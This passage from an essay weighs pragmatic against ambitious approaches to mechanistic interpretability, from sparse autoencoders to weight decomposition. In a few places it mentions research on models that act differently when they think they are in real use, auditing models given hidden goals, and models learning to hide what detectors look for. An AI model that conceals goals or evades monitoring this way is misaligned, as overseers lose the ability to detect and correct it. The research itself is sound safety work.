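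The example supports simple methods better than it supports the rest of the programme. By Google DeepMind's own account, Lindsey's project began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of letting them guide the research. Google DeepMind also points out that the subtracted direction might contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour it appeared to reveal. The team doubts this, but ruling it out requires finding the mechanism by which the direction affects the model.

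Judging a method by its use can include testing whether it helps researchers understand a model, even if it leads to no product. One task the team recommends is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it. The team still values SAEs for this sort of search. It cites latents that are active when a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and amplifying them can make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

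The first comment under the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, least of all within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods carry extra overhead but have to outperform methods without it, so the work that survives is whatever wins the comparison, whether or not anyone understands more as a result. On this view, a field can't judge work by both performance and understanding, because the measure with numbers displaces the other. Another commenter took the opposite side, quoting Kuhn, who held that a paradigm gains its status by solving problems that researchers already consider pressing.

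Google DeepMind concedes part of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but say some should continue. They answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are simply giving up, and accept that in a strict sense they are. Nanda had said much the same in an interview with Wiblin for the organisation 80,000 Hours. He came across as thinking the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead, and said he had become "a big convert to probes".

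### The case for full understanding

Within days, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each printed value gives a small, possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. He also argues that someone who doesn't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to fail.

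Gao disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks measurable goals. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values calculated from their explanations and measure how much worse the network performs. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so the field uses weaker ones. He worries that researchers have little reason to adopt stricter tests, because a more rigorous paper may look no more impressive than an older, looser one.

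As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. One, from 2022, has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The other, from OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), has about half a dozen channels and neurons.

This is a large improvement, but on a different kind of model. The 2022 circuit came from a model that already existed, while Gao's team trained new models with most of their weights at zero. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder and guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. He also says that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the approach "a very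 ambitious bet".

A commenter asked what full understanding could mean. If it means being able to answer any question about a system, a person would have to take in all of the system's detail, which seems impossible, but if well-supported guesses are enough, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one. Even good guesses are hard to test, because when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts partly take over. The best reply in the discussion was that developers who use a detector to change a model reward it for hiding whatever the detector looks for, and that a deeper understanding may hold up longer under that pressure.

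Gao's position doesn't depend on any one unit. He lists attribution graphs and parameter decomposition alongside his own team's sparse models as promising directions. If he is right, the variety of units in 2026 is appropriate, because researchers don't yet know which unit is best.

### The case that the search is misguided

Hendrycks and Hiscott took the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They think researchers have kept changing the unit of analysis because explaining a neural network from its parts is the wrong approach. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason why networks should be easier to understand from their parts.

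Their strongest argument is that a short explanation of a large model must leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured what the model does, the model could presumably have been far smaller.

One of the past decade's disappointments that bears on SAEs concerns saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on. A 2020 paper found that these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Five years later, many people trusted scores for SAE latents, but partly random dictionaries turned out to score as well or nearly as well. In both cases, researchers had accepted plausible results without first checking what the method produces when there is little or nothing to find.

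Other claims in the essay are weaker. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is hard to reconcile with the swap, published two months earlier, that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The newsletter edition says Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The website edition correctly says it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders, although by December the broader claim was close to the truth.

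Christopher Potts answers the argument from complexity in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be a good deal easier to study than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up. He is right that networks are easier to experiment on, since nobody can rerun a brain with one connection changed, but this doesn't address their size. The graph for the single word "her" has 150 subcomponents, in a model with 67 million weights, which is evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's view.

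They propose working from the top down instead, with directions that represent high-level properties such as honesty. Google DeepMind's favourite example, the direction found from one pair of prompts, is closer to this approach than to any of the units in the table. But a single direction for honesty compresses a model even more than a dictionary does. If the objection to mechanistic explanations is that they lose unusual cases, it applies at least as strongly to such a direction.

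When Google DeepMind announced its pragmatic turn, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for being open about it, since "most people pivot quietly", and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. By then the two sides agreed on a good deal. Google DeepMind's team believes that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It thinks researchers have made little progress on the rules of thumb, and it is content to work with the legible structure.

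In 2026, researchers' changes of mind were easier to see in what they built than in what they declared. Transluce returned to neurons. Anthropic introduced directions defined by their effect on a model's words, without claiming that these directions cover everything. Bushnaq and colleagues kept decomposing weights and reported that the pieces they get differ considerably from run to run, which makes it harder to claim that there is one true list of pieces to find.

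### Three tests for each move

To count as progress, a new unit should remove the failure that discredited the old one without losing what the old one did well. Otherwise, researchers are only exchanging one problem for another. The new unit should also allow predictions or edits that nobody could make before, because a tidier description may not reflect the network.

The move from neurons to SAE latents passes the first test only in part. Many latents do seem to respond to one thing. But the latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short", so a clear description can still be wrong, and partly random dictionaries score almost as well on the usual measure of clarity. The move fails the second test because latents, unlike neurons, do not reproduce the network exactly, and the error sometimes affects the output a great deal. The move does better on the third test, because latents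 led researchers to things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's record of which people it has information about. Probes and prompts usually work better for a concept someone can already name.

Much of the later work on SAEs was closer to drift. Researchers kept improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and Google DeepMind's team now says that it couldn't tell what those improvements meant. Chanin's audit also suggests drift, since most benchmark scores could not distinguish real differences between similar designs from random variation. Matryoshka training is an exception, because it reduced a specific fault, absorption.

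Transcoders did what Dunefsky and colleagues wanted. Researchers could predict from the weights alone what a latent would respond to, and the latents were about as easy to interpret as those of SAEs. The move to transcoders was the clearest step forward of the four, and no crisis prompted it. But it introduced a new kind of error, because a transcoder can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. In full attribution graphs, the connections also depend on the prompt again.

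Weight components fix some of the earlier failures but not others. The number of pieces no longer grows with the space available, as it did with splitting. The components also add up to the network, so researchers don't need a separate error term. However, runs agree less than they do for ordinary transcoders, and at least one subcomponent in the published examples responds to unrelated kinds of text. The second test is the hardest for this move, because transcoders have worked on a commercial model and the weight method has so far worked only on small ones. In return, researchers can follow one attention mechanism across several heads, and they changed how a model completes emoticons by editing a single piece, with no training. *On optimism for interpretability*, from Goodfire, the company developing the method, names precise edits of this kind as one of its main aims, but nobody outside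 the team has yet shown how often they work.

The return to neurons is hard to reconcile with steady progress. By using neurons, Arora and colleagues avoided both the error a dictionary introduces and the need to train one, and their circuits were about as small as those made of latents. Neurons are still polysemantic, but a fairer comparison with latents from the start might have kept more people working on them.
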